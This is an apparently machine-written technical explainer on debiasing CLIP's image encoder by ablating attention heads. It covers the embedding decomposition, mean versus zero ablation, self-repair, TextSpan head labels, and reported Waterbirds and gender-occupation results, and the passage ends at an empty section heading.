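# Removing attention heads from CLIP to reduce spurious cues and social bias

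## The problem: CLIP classifies by background and by gender

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that map pictures and sentences into one common space, so that a computer can measure how well a caption fits an image. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and other groups have since trained open versions on public data. People use CLIP to sort photographs into categories, to search image collections and as a building block in larger systems. Its classifications depend on cues that should be irrelevant: the scenery behind a bird changes which kind of bird CLIP assigns, and the gender of the person in a photograph changes which job it assigns. Since 2023 a few research groups have tried to remove such dependencies by deleting the output of small parts of the network, called attention heads, with no further training. It is still unclear how precisely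 these deletions target the unwanted dependencies, and whether the benefit carries over to other data.

### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A CLIP model has two halves. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Because both kinds live in the same space, one can compare a picture with a sentence directly, and CLIP does so with cosine similarity:

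sim(image, text) = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The model scores every image in a batch against every text, about a billion combinations, and training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low.

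To classify images with the trained model, a user puts each candidate class into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The model predicts the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

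This training does not separate an object from its surroundings. If most captions that mention ducks come with pictures of ponds, water in the picture is good evidence for the word "duck", and an encoder that detects the water will match more pairs correctly than one that ignores it.

### Inside the image encoder

The image encoders discussed here are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, classifies images very well when it receives them as a sequence of small square patches. ViT-L-14, the CLIP model that comes up most often in this work, cuts each image into 256 patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It then adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information about the whole image.

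The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first stage, several attention heads work in parallel. To update the class token, each head computes a weight for every token in the image, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix specific to that head, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the class token. The second stage is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network that processes each token separately and adds its result to that token.

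Neither stage overwrites anything, which makes it possible to remove heads. After the last layer, the class token holds the total of everything the heads and MLP blocks have added to it, and a final linear step turns this total into the image embedding. ViT-L-14 has 24 layers of 16 heads each, or 384 heads. A head contribution is the vector that one head adds directly to the final embedding.

### Waterbirds: an average that hides a failure

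A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the data but does not define it. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from a well-known bird collection, cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue.

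A group is the set of images that share both a class and a cue value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training set of 4,795 images, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each class on its matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 images for validation and 5,794 for testing. In both of these splits, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the combinations that are rare in training are numerous enough to measure.

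The measure for this design is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the usual way, and it got 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but only 60.0% on its worst group.

CLIP has the same weakness without any training on Waterbirds. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) reports zero-shot classification results for OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP trained on the public LAION-2B collection. The accuracies below come from that paper and are for the unedited ViT-L-14. The shares are rounded. The training shares are calculated from the 95/5 split and the 56 waterbirds on land, and the test shares from the balanced backgrounds and the paper's overall accuracy.

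| Group | Accuracy | Share of test images | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 11% | 22% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 11% | 1% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 39% | 4% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 39% | 73% |
| Average with these shares | | 73.1% | about 92% |

The model classifies landbirds over water correctly 47.7% of the time (third row), slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Its accuracy is 47 points higher when landbirds appear in front of a forest. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds cannot explain the gap, since the birds on matching backgrounds are cut-outs too.

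The last row shows that the same four accuracies average to 73% or 92%, depending on how common mismatched birds and backgrounds are. On a collection like the training set, where most birds appear against their expected background, this model would seem excellent, and its near-chance accuracy on landbirds over water would lower its average by about two points. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the training shares, while the 73.1% is an unweighted average over the test images, so two average accuracies on Waterbirds may not be comparable. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on these weights.

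Gandelsman and colleagues also tested a larger model, ViT-H-14, which has higher overall accuracy (77.0%) but lower worst-group accuracy (37.2%). For this model, the worst group is waterbirds on land, but it recognises only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, so it seems to favour "landbird" whatever the background. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore reflect both dependence on the cue and a general tendency to predict one class, and separating the two requires checking all four groups.

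### The same failure with people

Social bias can be described in the same way, with a person's occupation in place of the bird's class and the person's gender in place of the background. The groups are then female doctors, male doctors, female nurses and so on. A classifier is biased in this sense if its accuracy for a job depends on the gender of the person shown. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes every example by an image, its correct class and a spurious attribute, which may be a background or a gender.

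The gender bias is clearest for doctors. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, gave ViT-L-14 photographs from FACET, a fairness benchmark with labels for occupation, gender and age, and had it choose among 42 occupations. The unedited model recognised 37.2% of the male doctors and 13.4% of the female ones. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the male ones. The pattern reverses for nurses. The model recognised 83.1% of the female nurses and 44.9% of the male ones, and it labelled 20.1% of the male nurses as doctors, against 3.1% of the female ones.

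CLIP classifies even male doctors as nurses slightly more often than as doctors. It is poor at recognising doctors in these pictures, and its use of gender makes it much worse at recognising female doctors. Removing gender from the decision would therefore not by itself produce a good doctor classifier.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had found related patterns in the original CLIP. They used it to label portraits of members of the US Congress. When they set a low threshold for accepting a label, the labels for women included "nanny" and "housekeeper", and those for men included "prisoner" and "mobster". With a different set of labels, CLIP disproportionately attached "executive" and "doctor" to men and words about hair to women. They also had CLIP classify 10,000 face images using demographic, crime-related and animal labels. It put 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female faces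 into a crime-related class. It put about 14% of the images of Black people into a non-human class, compared with under 8% for every other racial category.

Two further results from those probes matter for any attempt at repair. First, CLIP identifies gender extremely well, with accuracy above 95% in every racial category of the face dataset and 100% on the members of Congress. The embedding clearly contains gender information, which can affect the score of any label whose text lies in a gendered direction. Second, the measured bias depends on the list of classes as well as the image encoder, so a bias figure for CLIP applies only to a particular combination of the two. CLIP placed people under 20 in the crime-related and animal classes more often than most, but when Radford and colleagues added the label "child", without changing the image encoder, the number placed there fell drastically.

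Gender also differs from the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which are irrelevant to a bird's species by construction, so a bird classifier can ignore them without losing anything. Gender should not affect whether CLIP classifies someone as a doctor, but a search for "a photo of a woman" needs the same embedding to encode it. Deleting gender information from the embedding could fix the occupation classifier but make the search less accurate.

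### Repair without retraining

More training can reduce this problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and with strong enough regularisation (limits on how closely a network may fit its training data) they raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%. Their method needs to know which group each training image belongs to, so someone has to identify the cue in advance and label it in thousands of images. Yeo and colleagues object that extensive fine-tuning can require too much computation for large models. Training the largest of the original CLIP vision transformers took 12 days on 256 graphics processors. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, but it still changes a general-purpose model to suit one task, when the attraction of CLIP is that anyone can type in a new list of classes and use it at once.

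Removing attention heads could be a smaller change, because it leaves all the other weights and the text prompts as they were and can be undone. The image embedding is a sum of contributions, so each class score is also a sum, up to a common scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP is classifying a picture of a landbird over water. The heads that respond to the bird's shape and plumage put "landbird" 0.03 ahead of "waterbird", but a few heads that respond to scenery put it 0.05 behind, so the model wrongly chooses "waterbird" by 0.02. Removing the scenery heads' contributions, either by setting them to zero or by fixing them at their average over many images, leaves the lead of 0.03. Whether this works on a real model depends on how cleanly its heads separate scenery from other information. A head that carries scenery may also carry something the classifier needs, and scenery may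 reach the embedding through heads that were not removed.

Gandelsman and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024. They described each head with short texts, manually selected the heads that seemed to deal with location, and removed them for the Waterbirds dataset. In 2025, Yeo and colleagues replaced the manual selection with a procedure that compares the model's wrong and right predictions, and they addressed gender and occupation as well as backgrounds. In March 2026, Yasser and colleagues searched for the heads that carry gender and age in photographs of people at work. They removed heads to locate the bias and explicitly did not propose removal as a fix.

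## Splitting the image embedding and deleting a head

Deleting a head from CLIP without retraining means removing one vector from the sum that makes up the image embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues worked out how to write the embedding as this sum, and Yeo and colleagues use the same formulas.

### From layers to heads

Write z₀ for the class token as it enters the first layer, aₗ for what the attention heads of layer l add to it, and mₗ for what that layer's MLP block adds. Each stage only adds, so after L layers the class token is

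z = z₀ + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L) + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

The final linear step multiplies z by a matrix P. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results. Leaving out a normalisation step for the moment, the image embedding e is therefore

e = P z₀ + (P a₁ + … + P a_L) + (P m₁ + … + P m_L)

The attention terms split further, because the heads of a layer simply add their outputs together. Number the class token 0 and the patches 1 to N, and let αᵢ be the weight that a head gives to token i, zᵢ that token's vector and W the head's own matrix. The contribution of head h in layer l is then

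c(l, h) = P (α₀ W z₀ + α₁ W z₁ + … + α_N W z_N)

where the weights, the matrix W and the token vectors are those that head h meets in layer l. For ViT-L-14 the whole embedding is then a sum of 409 vectors: one from the initial class token, 384 from the heads and 24 from the MLP blocks. Each has 768 entries and lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so one can compare a single head's contribution with a sentence. TextSpan, the algorithm that labels heads with text, depends on this.

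To see what a head does to a decision between two classes, scale the text embeddings of "landbird" and "waterbird" to length 1 and call them t_land and t_water. The lead of "landbird" over "waterbird" is

lead = e · (t_land − t_water) / (length of e)

Since e is a sum, the numerator is also a sum, and each head contributes c(l, h) · (t_land − t_water) to it. Yeo and colleagues start from the same difference when they score heads.

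The sum is exact for any one image, but its terms are not independent, because the weights αᵢ and token vectors zᵢ in a late layer depend on all the layers before it. A head in layer 21 can therefore affect the embedding directly, through its own term, and indirectly, by changing the terms of later heads. Its term includes only the direct effect.

### The final normalisation

Many CLIP implementations, including the OpenCLIP models in these experiments, normalise the class token before the projection. Layer normalisation subtracts the average μ of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β to each entry:

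LN(z) = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

This means the terms in the sum are no longer independent, because σ depends on all of them. Changing one head's output changes σ, which changes every other head's share.

Gandelsman and colleagues get around this by running the unedited model on the image, recording μ and σ, and treating them as constants from then on. Rearranged, the formula becomes

LN(z) = (γ / σ) z − (μγ / σ − β)

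The factor γ/σ goes into the matrix P, so the first part splits into terms as before. The bracketed expression is a single vector for the whole image. It is divided equally among the attention terms, so each head contribution in ViT-L-14 includes 1/384 of it.

When a user deletes a head, μ and σ stay at their unedited values. A network run without the head's output would compute new ones, so its embedding would differ slightly from the edited one. The difference in scale matters little for classification. A new σ would rescale every part of the embedding except the constant part from β, so it could change the ranking of the classes only by changing that part's relative weight. Keeping μ and σ fixed makes the edit exactly additive, so removing five heads changes the numerator of the lead by the sum of the five separate changes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026),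 which scores heads in language models in a similar way, warns that such scores may not add up to the true effect of an intervention, since the final normalisation and the interactions between layers can be nonlinear.

The layers inside the network also normalise their inputs. That does not disturb the sum, which uses only what each layer adds.

### Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers

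Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to test which of the 409 terms matter on ImageNet. Mean ablation replaces a term with its average over the validation images, so that the term no longer differs between images. They ablated all the MLP terms at once, and in a further test they also ablated what the heads draw from the class token, leaving only what the heads draw from the image patches.

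| Model | Unedited accuracy | All MLP terms averaged | MLP terms and class-token part averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

ViT-L-14 loses 1.1 points of accuracy when all 24 MLP blocks stop contributing anything specific to the image. Yeo and colleagues leave out the MLP blocks because this effect is so small. Gandelsman and colleagues also averaged out the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell steeply. In ViT-L-14, those four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads, and Gandelsman and colleagues went on to label those 64.

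The early layers and the MLP blocks are still essential because the late heads work on their output. The experiment also measured accuracy on a thousand ImageNet classes, which is a coarse measure of a term's importance. A term that hardly helps distinguish a teapot from a tractor can still change a close decision between two kinds of bird. Looking only at late heads is a sensible start, but the table does not rule out that some background or gender information reaches the embedding through the MLP terms.

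### Zero ablation, mean ablation and a worked example

Zero ablation replaces a head's contribution with the zero vector, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average contribution over some set of images. Either replacement is the same for every image, so the head's contribution can no longer be used to distinguish a pond from a forest. Mean ablation keeps the part of the contribution that is common to all images.

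This example uses an invented model with one head that responds to the species and one that responds to the background. The numbers below are the heads' contributions to the landbird lead, so a positive total means the model predicts "landbird". The background head's average contribution is −0.005.

| | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Species head | +0.030 | +0.010 |
| Background head | −0.045 | −0.045 |
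| Everything else | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Lead before the edit | −0.010: "waterbird", wrong | −0.030: "waterbird", right |
| Background head after mean ablation | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Lead after the edit | +0.030: "landbird", right | +0.010: "landbird", wrong |

The edit moves both images by the same +0.040. It corrects the landbird, whose species head was already right. The waterbird is a hard picture, perhaps a small or blurred bird, and its species head slightly favours "landbird". The model had classified it correctly because of the water, so removing that cue makes the classification wrong. An edit that works as intended can therefore lower accuracy in the groups where the cue used to help. Yeo and colleagues observed this trade-off on Waterbirds in two rival methods that correct the whole image or text embedding instead of individual heads. Both methods raised accuracy on the mismatched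 groups but lowered it on the matched ones.

The result of the edit also depends on which images go into the average. Suppose the background head adds −0.045 over water and +0.035 over land. On a collection with equal numbers of each, such as the Waterbirds test set, its average is −0.005, the value in the table. About 74% of the Waterbirds training images have land backgrounds, so the average over those images would be about +0.014. Consider a waterbird on land that gets −0.010 from the species head and +0.005 from everything else. Before the edit, its lead is +0.030, and the model wrongly answers "landbird". Using the balanced average changes the lead to −0.010, which corrects the answer. The training-set average leaves the lead at +0.009 and the answer wrong, even though both edits remove the same information.

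The average is a constant, so computing it over a different set of images moves the numerator of the lead by the same amount for every image, which in effect shifts the boundary between the two classes. Part of a gain in worst-group accuracy can come from this shift, particularly in a model that already favours one class, as ViT-H-14 does with "landbird". Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over ImageNet in their tests of the layers, while Yeo and colleagues average over the dataset they are working on.

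The number of images in the average seems to matter less than their content. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) averaged over only 256 ImageNet images when ablating several vision networks. They repeated the scoring on 48,000 images not used in any average, because the original 256 were also in their evaluation set. No effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points. However, the images they averaged came from the same collection as their test images, so this check does not cover averages from a collection with a different mix of backgrounds.

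Zero ablation also differs from mean ablation by a constant, the average contribution of the deleted heads. Yeo and colleagues report no difference between the two, which would be expected if the average contribution of their heads hardly favours either class. In the invented example, zero ablation gives +0.035 for the landbird on water, +0.015 for the waterbird on water and −0.005 for the waterbird on land, so all three answers are the same as with the balanced average. A head with a large constant part would behave differently, so it is worth trying both methods when editing other heads or using other classes.

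### What happens to the embedding's length

Removing a head's contribution usually changes both the length and the direction of the image embedding. The length doesn't affect classification, because CLIP divides every class score for an image by the length of that image's embedding, and dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Image search compares many image embeddings with one text embedding, and deleting a head can change the length of each image embedding by a different amount. Suppose images A and B both have embeddings of length 1, and their dot products with the query are 0.25 and 0.24, so A ranks first. If we delete a head that contributes nothing in the direction of the query, the dot products stay the same. But if B's embedding shrinks to length 0.90 while A's stays at 1, B's cosine similarity rises to 0.24/0.90 = 0.267 and B overtakes A.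 A program that doesn't divide by the new lengths would still rank A first. Researchers should therefore specify whether they normalise the edited embeddings again, both in search experiments and in any application that accepts a label only above a fixed score.

Removing a single head can change retrieval results. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP model in turn and measured retrieval each time. Some ablations raised mean recall (the share of correct matches among the top results, averaged over several cut-offs) by up to 1.2%. The best result of 144 attempts is partly due to luck. But ablating all the individually harmful heads together improved retrieval further on several test subsets, which is harder to attribute to luck.

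### What subtraction leaves in place

A head has a direct effect on the image embedding through its own term in the sum, and an indirect effect through the input it gives to later layers. The total effect includes both. Gandelsman and colleagues analyse only direct effects, which they list as a limitation. The head removal described so far subtracts the direct effect and leaves the later layers' terms unchanged.

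One can also ablate the head inside the forward pass by replacing its output where the network computes it and running all later layers on the altered tokens. This changes the head's total effect, including its effect through the later layers.

The two edits can give different results for the landbird on water. Suppose the +0.005 from "everything else" includes −0.010 from a later head that detects the scenery through the background head's output. Subtracting the background head's direct effect leaves that −0.010 in place and gives the table's lead of +0.030. Ablating the background head in the forward pass could also remove the −0.010, raising the lead to +0.040. But if another head that previously contributed nothing now responds to the water and adds −0.030, the lead is only +0.010, and much of the dependence on the background has returned through that head.

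Subtraction avoids this second problem, because no part of the network runs again. It also takes little compute, since a researcher can run each image once, store the head contributions and then test any combination of heads by addition. But traces of the cue remain in later terms, and how much remains should depend on the head's position. A head in the last layer is followed only by that layer's MLP block and the final normalisation, while a head in the fourth layer from the end is followed by three more attention layers.

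### Do vision transformers repair themselves?

Researchers first described the compensating response in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues illustrated it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) with a toy network that has a main component and a backup. The main component normally supplies the whole output, and the backup supplies it only when the main component is set to zero. Ablation therefore measures a total effect of zero for the main component, even though it was supplying the whole output. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that this self-repair is common but incomplete, and that it occurs even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them.

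For CLIP itself, the best measurement concerns neurons, the individual units inside the MLP blocks. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) ablated all the neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B-32 in two ways. First, they replaced the neurons' outputs with averages inside the forward pass and let the later layers run, which gave an ImageNet accuracy of 52.3%. Second, they calculated what the neurons contribute to the embedding through the later attention heads, keeping those heads' attention weights unchanged, and replaced only that contribution with its average. This gave an accuracy of 29.6%.

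Ablating the neurons inside the forward pass interferes with more routes through the network than the calculated ablation does, yet it does less damage. The paper's explanation is self-repair. The 23-point gap is hard to dismiss, but it could have another source. Later layers may normally cancel part of what the neurons send through the attention heads. If so, removing the neurons at the source removes both the signal and its cancellation, while the calculated ablation removes only the signal. Under either explanation, the calculated effect along one route poorly predicted what happened when the whole network ran. These neurons matter a great deal despite the small direct effect of the MLP blocks, because their influence reaches the embedding through later heads.

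The evidence that later layers compensate for ablated attention heads is weaker for CLIP. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied ViT-bigG/14, a CLIP image encoder with 48 layers. They used an image generator to draw a picture of what each head contributes directly, then ablated heads and measured how far the embedding moved. Heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to matter more, but ablating some of them had little effect. The authors say this "likely reflects the Hydra effect", though they did not test that explanation. In another experiment, they pasted an object such as a flower over an ImageNet photograph and ablated, one after another, the heads whose pictures showed the flower. This moved the embedding back towards that of the original photograph more than ablating the same number of other heads at random, so any compensation by later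 layers was only partial.

Experiments on other vision networks provide similar but inconclusive evidence. Kousar and Zia ablated whole blocks in MambaVision, which combines attention with layers that process the patches as a sequence. Removing every block of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Random disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks compensate for one another's content. But redundancy could produce much the same pattern without any block changing its behaviour. If two blocks always supply the same information, removing either one reduces accuracy only a little, while removing both reduces it a lot. Such redundancy would also affect subtraction in CLIP, because a second scenery head would keep supplying the cue that the user meant to delete.

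Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, ablated heads in four video transformers, each with 24 layers of 16 heads, like ViT-L-14. In one of them, V-JEPA, they could remove about half of the heads, starting with the least important, and accuracy on four tasks stayed largely the same. They also tested whether the immediate change from ablating a head predicts the head's importance. The size of the change directly after the attention stage was almost unrelated to importance rank (a correlation of −0.05, where a negative value means that more important heads cause larger changes). The correlation was still weak after the MLP block of the same layer, at −0.21. When they kept only the less important half of the heads, the MLP blocks recovered some of the lost performance, but only by adapting during further training, so this result does not show that a frozen network repairs itself.

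None of these experiments compares the two edits on the heads that people remove from CLIP to reduce bias. A simple test would ablate the same background heads once by subtraction and once inside the forward pass, using the same averages, and measure accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups. If the forward-pass edit did better on the mismatched groups, subtraction would be leaving usable traces of the background in later layers. If it did worse, compensation would be a likely reason, though damage to what the later layers need to recognise birds could produce the same result.

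## Choosing heads by reading their text labels

Subtracting a head is simple arithmetic, but someone must first choose which heads to subtract. In the first published method for choosing them, an algorithm describes each head in words, and a person then marks the heads whose descriptions match the unwanted cue. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote the algorithm, TextSpan, and applied it to the 64 heads in the last four attention layers of ViT-L-14.

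### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan works on one head at a time and needs two inputs: the head's contributions to the embeddings of many ImageNet images, and a pool of short image descriptions, which CLIP's text encoder turns into vectors. The aim is a short list of descriptions that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in the head's contributions. Write c₁ to c_K for the contributions on K images and c_avg for their average. The variance explained by a list T is then

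V(T) = (1/K) × sum over k of ‖projection of (cₖ − c_avg) onto the span of T‖²

where the span of T contains every vector that one can build by scaling and adding the text vectors in T. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, solves a similar problem exactly because it may choose any direction at all. TextSpan may choose only directions that belong to a sentence in the pool. No formula gives the best list under that restriction, so the algorithm picks sentences greedily:

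1. Project every sentence vector onto the space that the head's contributions span.
2. For each sentence, take the dot product of its vector r with the head's contribution on every image, and compute the variance of these numbers across images.
3. Add the sentence with the highest variance to the list.
4. Remove that sentence's direction from every contribution, replacing c with c − (c · r / r · r) r, and remove it from every other sentence vector in the same way.
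5. Go back to step 2 until the list is long enough.

Step 4 keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. In an invented example, a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains three sentences.

| Sentence | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of the sea | (1, 0) | 9.0 | already chosen |
| A photo of a harbour | (0.9, 0.1) | 7.3 | 0.01 |
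| A bright photo | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first label chosen is "sea". "Harbour" scored almost as high, but removing "sea" also removes almost everything "harbour" could explain, so the second label is "bright". Two of the four contributions point away from "sea". The label therefore names a direction along which the images differ, and reversing the sign of every contribution would not change it.

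To build the pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for generic image characteristics, one at a time and without repetition. After looking at the first results, they asked for more examples of certain patterns, such as colours and letters, and ended up with 3,498 sentences.

They tested the lists by projecting each late head's contribution onto 60 chosen descriptions and replacing everything else in the embedding with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the unedited model. This result only weakly supports the labels, because 60 independent directions would cover most of the space in which a head's contributions vary, whatever sentences they came from. ViT-L-14 splits the 1,024 entries of its class token among 16 heads, so each head's contributions vary in only about 64 dimensions. Better evidence for the labels is that the generated sentences gave higher accuracy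 than common English words or random vectors at every list length tested, from 10 to 60.

### Labels from ViT-L-14

Researchers write L22H13 for head 13 in layer 22. They number layers and heads from zero, so layer 23 is the last of the 24. The table lists some of the top five labels for each of seven heads.

| Head | Some of its top labels | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geographic places |
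| L22H13 | "Image taken in Thailand", "Picture taken in the Netherlands" | Geographic places |
| L22H2 | "Urban park greenery", "cozy home interior" | Kinds of scene |
| L22H6 | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds" | Animals |
| L23H5 | "Flowing water bodies", "A meadow" | Natural surroundings, plants |
| L21H14 | "Photo taken in Beijing, China", "Cheerful adolescents" | Places mixed with other things |
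| L22H9 | "A photo of food", "Hands in an embrace" | Nothing obvious |

Some of these labels match the images their heads respond to. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the ImageNet images on which a head's contribution was most similar to its top label, and the images generally fit the label. They also found that L22H13's response to a photograph of Paris came from the patches that show the Eiffel Tower.

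Heads like L22H9 are harder to interpret. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack a sentence that describes its role, or that the head may have a role only in combination with others.

### The 2023 Waterbirds edit

Gandelsman and colleagues used these labels in the first test of head removal as a repair for CLIP. They annotated the heads by hand, mean-ablated every head they had marked as "geolocation" or "image-location", and measured zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on ViT-L-14, from 45.6% to 57.5% on ViT-B-16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% on ViT-H-14. Ablating random heads also helped on two of the three models, though less, so the choice of heads does not account for the whole rise. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures, in per cent, before and after the edit.

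| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

The ViT-B-16 row probably has its two middle columns swapped. Weighted by the group sizes of the Waterbirds test set, the four accuracies average 71.7% before the edit and 77.0% after it, but the paper reports 76.7% and 83.8%. Swapping the two columns reproduces both reported averages, and the rows for the other two models are already consistent. The worst group for ViT-B-16 was therefore most likely waterbirds on land, but the worst-group accuracies do not change.

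The edit works best on ViT-L-14, where both mismatched groups improve by more than ten points and the matched groups barely change. On the other two models, accuracy for waterbirds on water falls, by 7.5 points on ViT-H-14 and 5.6 on ViT-B-16. The loss on ViT-H-14 cancels the gain for waterbirds on land, so the share of waterbirds recognised, averaged over the two backgrounds, goes from 53.5% to 52.8%. Overall accuracy on ViT-H-14 still rises by seven points because the model recognises more landbirds, which make up 78% of the test images. A search for waterbirds with this model would return no more of them after the edit, but fewer landbirds would be mixed in. With the group sizes of the test set, the share of true waterbirds among the images labelled "waterbird" rises from about 48% to 68%.

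Within one class, the accuracy gap between the two backgrounds measures dependence on the background more directly. On ViT-L-14, the gap falls from 47.1 to 22.0 points for landbirds and from 26.9 to 14.3 for waterbirds. On ViT-H-14, it falls from 25.4 to 10.1 for landbirds and from 32.6 to 19.0 for waterbirds. Between 40% and 58% of the original gap remains in these four cases, so a good deal of information about the background must still reach the embedding by other routes. ViT-B-16 fits the same pattern if its two columns are swapped.

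### A smaller gain in the 2025 measurement

Yeo and colleagues repeated the label-based edit two years later, as a baseline for their own method.

| Model | Worst group, Gandelsman and colleagues | Worst group, Yeo and colleagues | Average, Gandelsman and colleagues | Average, Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 49.7 → 62.3 | 76.7 → 83.8 | 72.1 → 76.7 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 44.5 → 61.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 72.3 → 78.5 |
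| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 50.3 → 58.7 | 77.0 → 84.1 | 69.5 → 71.5 |

The edit helps all three models again, and the worst group gains slightly more than it did in 2023 on ViT-B-16 and ViT-H-14. The most impressive 2023 result, on ViT-L-14, is smaller this time: the worst group gains 17.3 points instead of 25.2 and ends at 61.8% instead of 72.9%.

Before any heads are removed, ViT-H-14 already scores 13 points higher in the later paper, so part of the difference must come from something other than the edit. The cause has to be the prompts, the image preparation or the exact model weights. Yeo and colleagues used the template "A photo of a [class]". Gandelsman and colleagues do not give the prompts they used for Waterbirds.

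A difference in prompts could plausibly explain the direction of every change in the starting points. Suppose the later paper's prompts favoured "waterbird" slightly more on all images. Accuracy on landbirds would then fall, and so would the average on all three models, as it does (assuming both papers average over test images). Worst-group accuracy would rise where the worst group is waterbirds on land, which is true of ViT-H-14 and probably of ViT-B-16. It would fall on ViT-L-14, where the worst group is landbirds on water, and on the edited ViT-L-14, where the worst group is still the same. This guess fits the numbers, but Yeo and colleagues' results table gives only worst-group and average accuracy, so it can't be checked against the accuracy of each group.

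The edit may also have differed. Neither paper lists the heads that its annotators marked, and Gandelsman and colleagues publish labels only for ViT-L-14, so readers can't reconstruct their choice for the other two models. They also don't state which images they averaged for this experiment, and a different set would shift the boundary between the classes. Their main text describes mean ablation, but the caption of the table with the overall accuracies describes zeroing. Researchers also tend to put less care into a baseline than into their own method. Any of these could explain part of the 11-point gap between the two edited ViT-L-14 models, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell which did.

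### What the labels can miss

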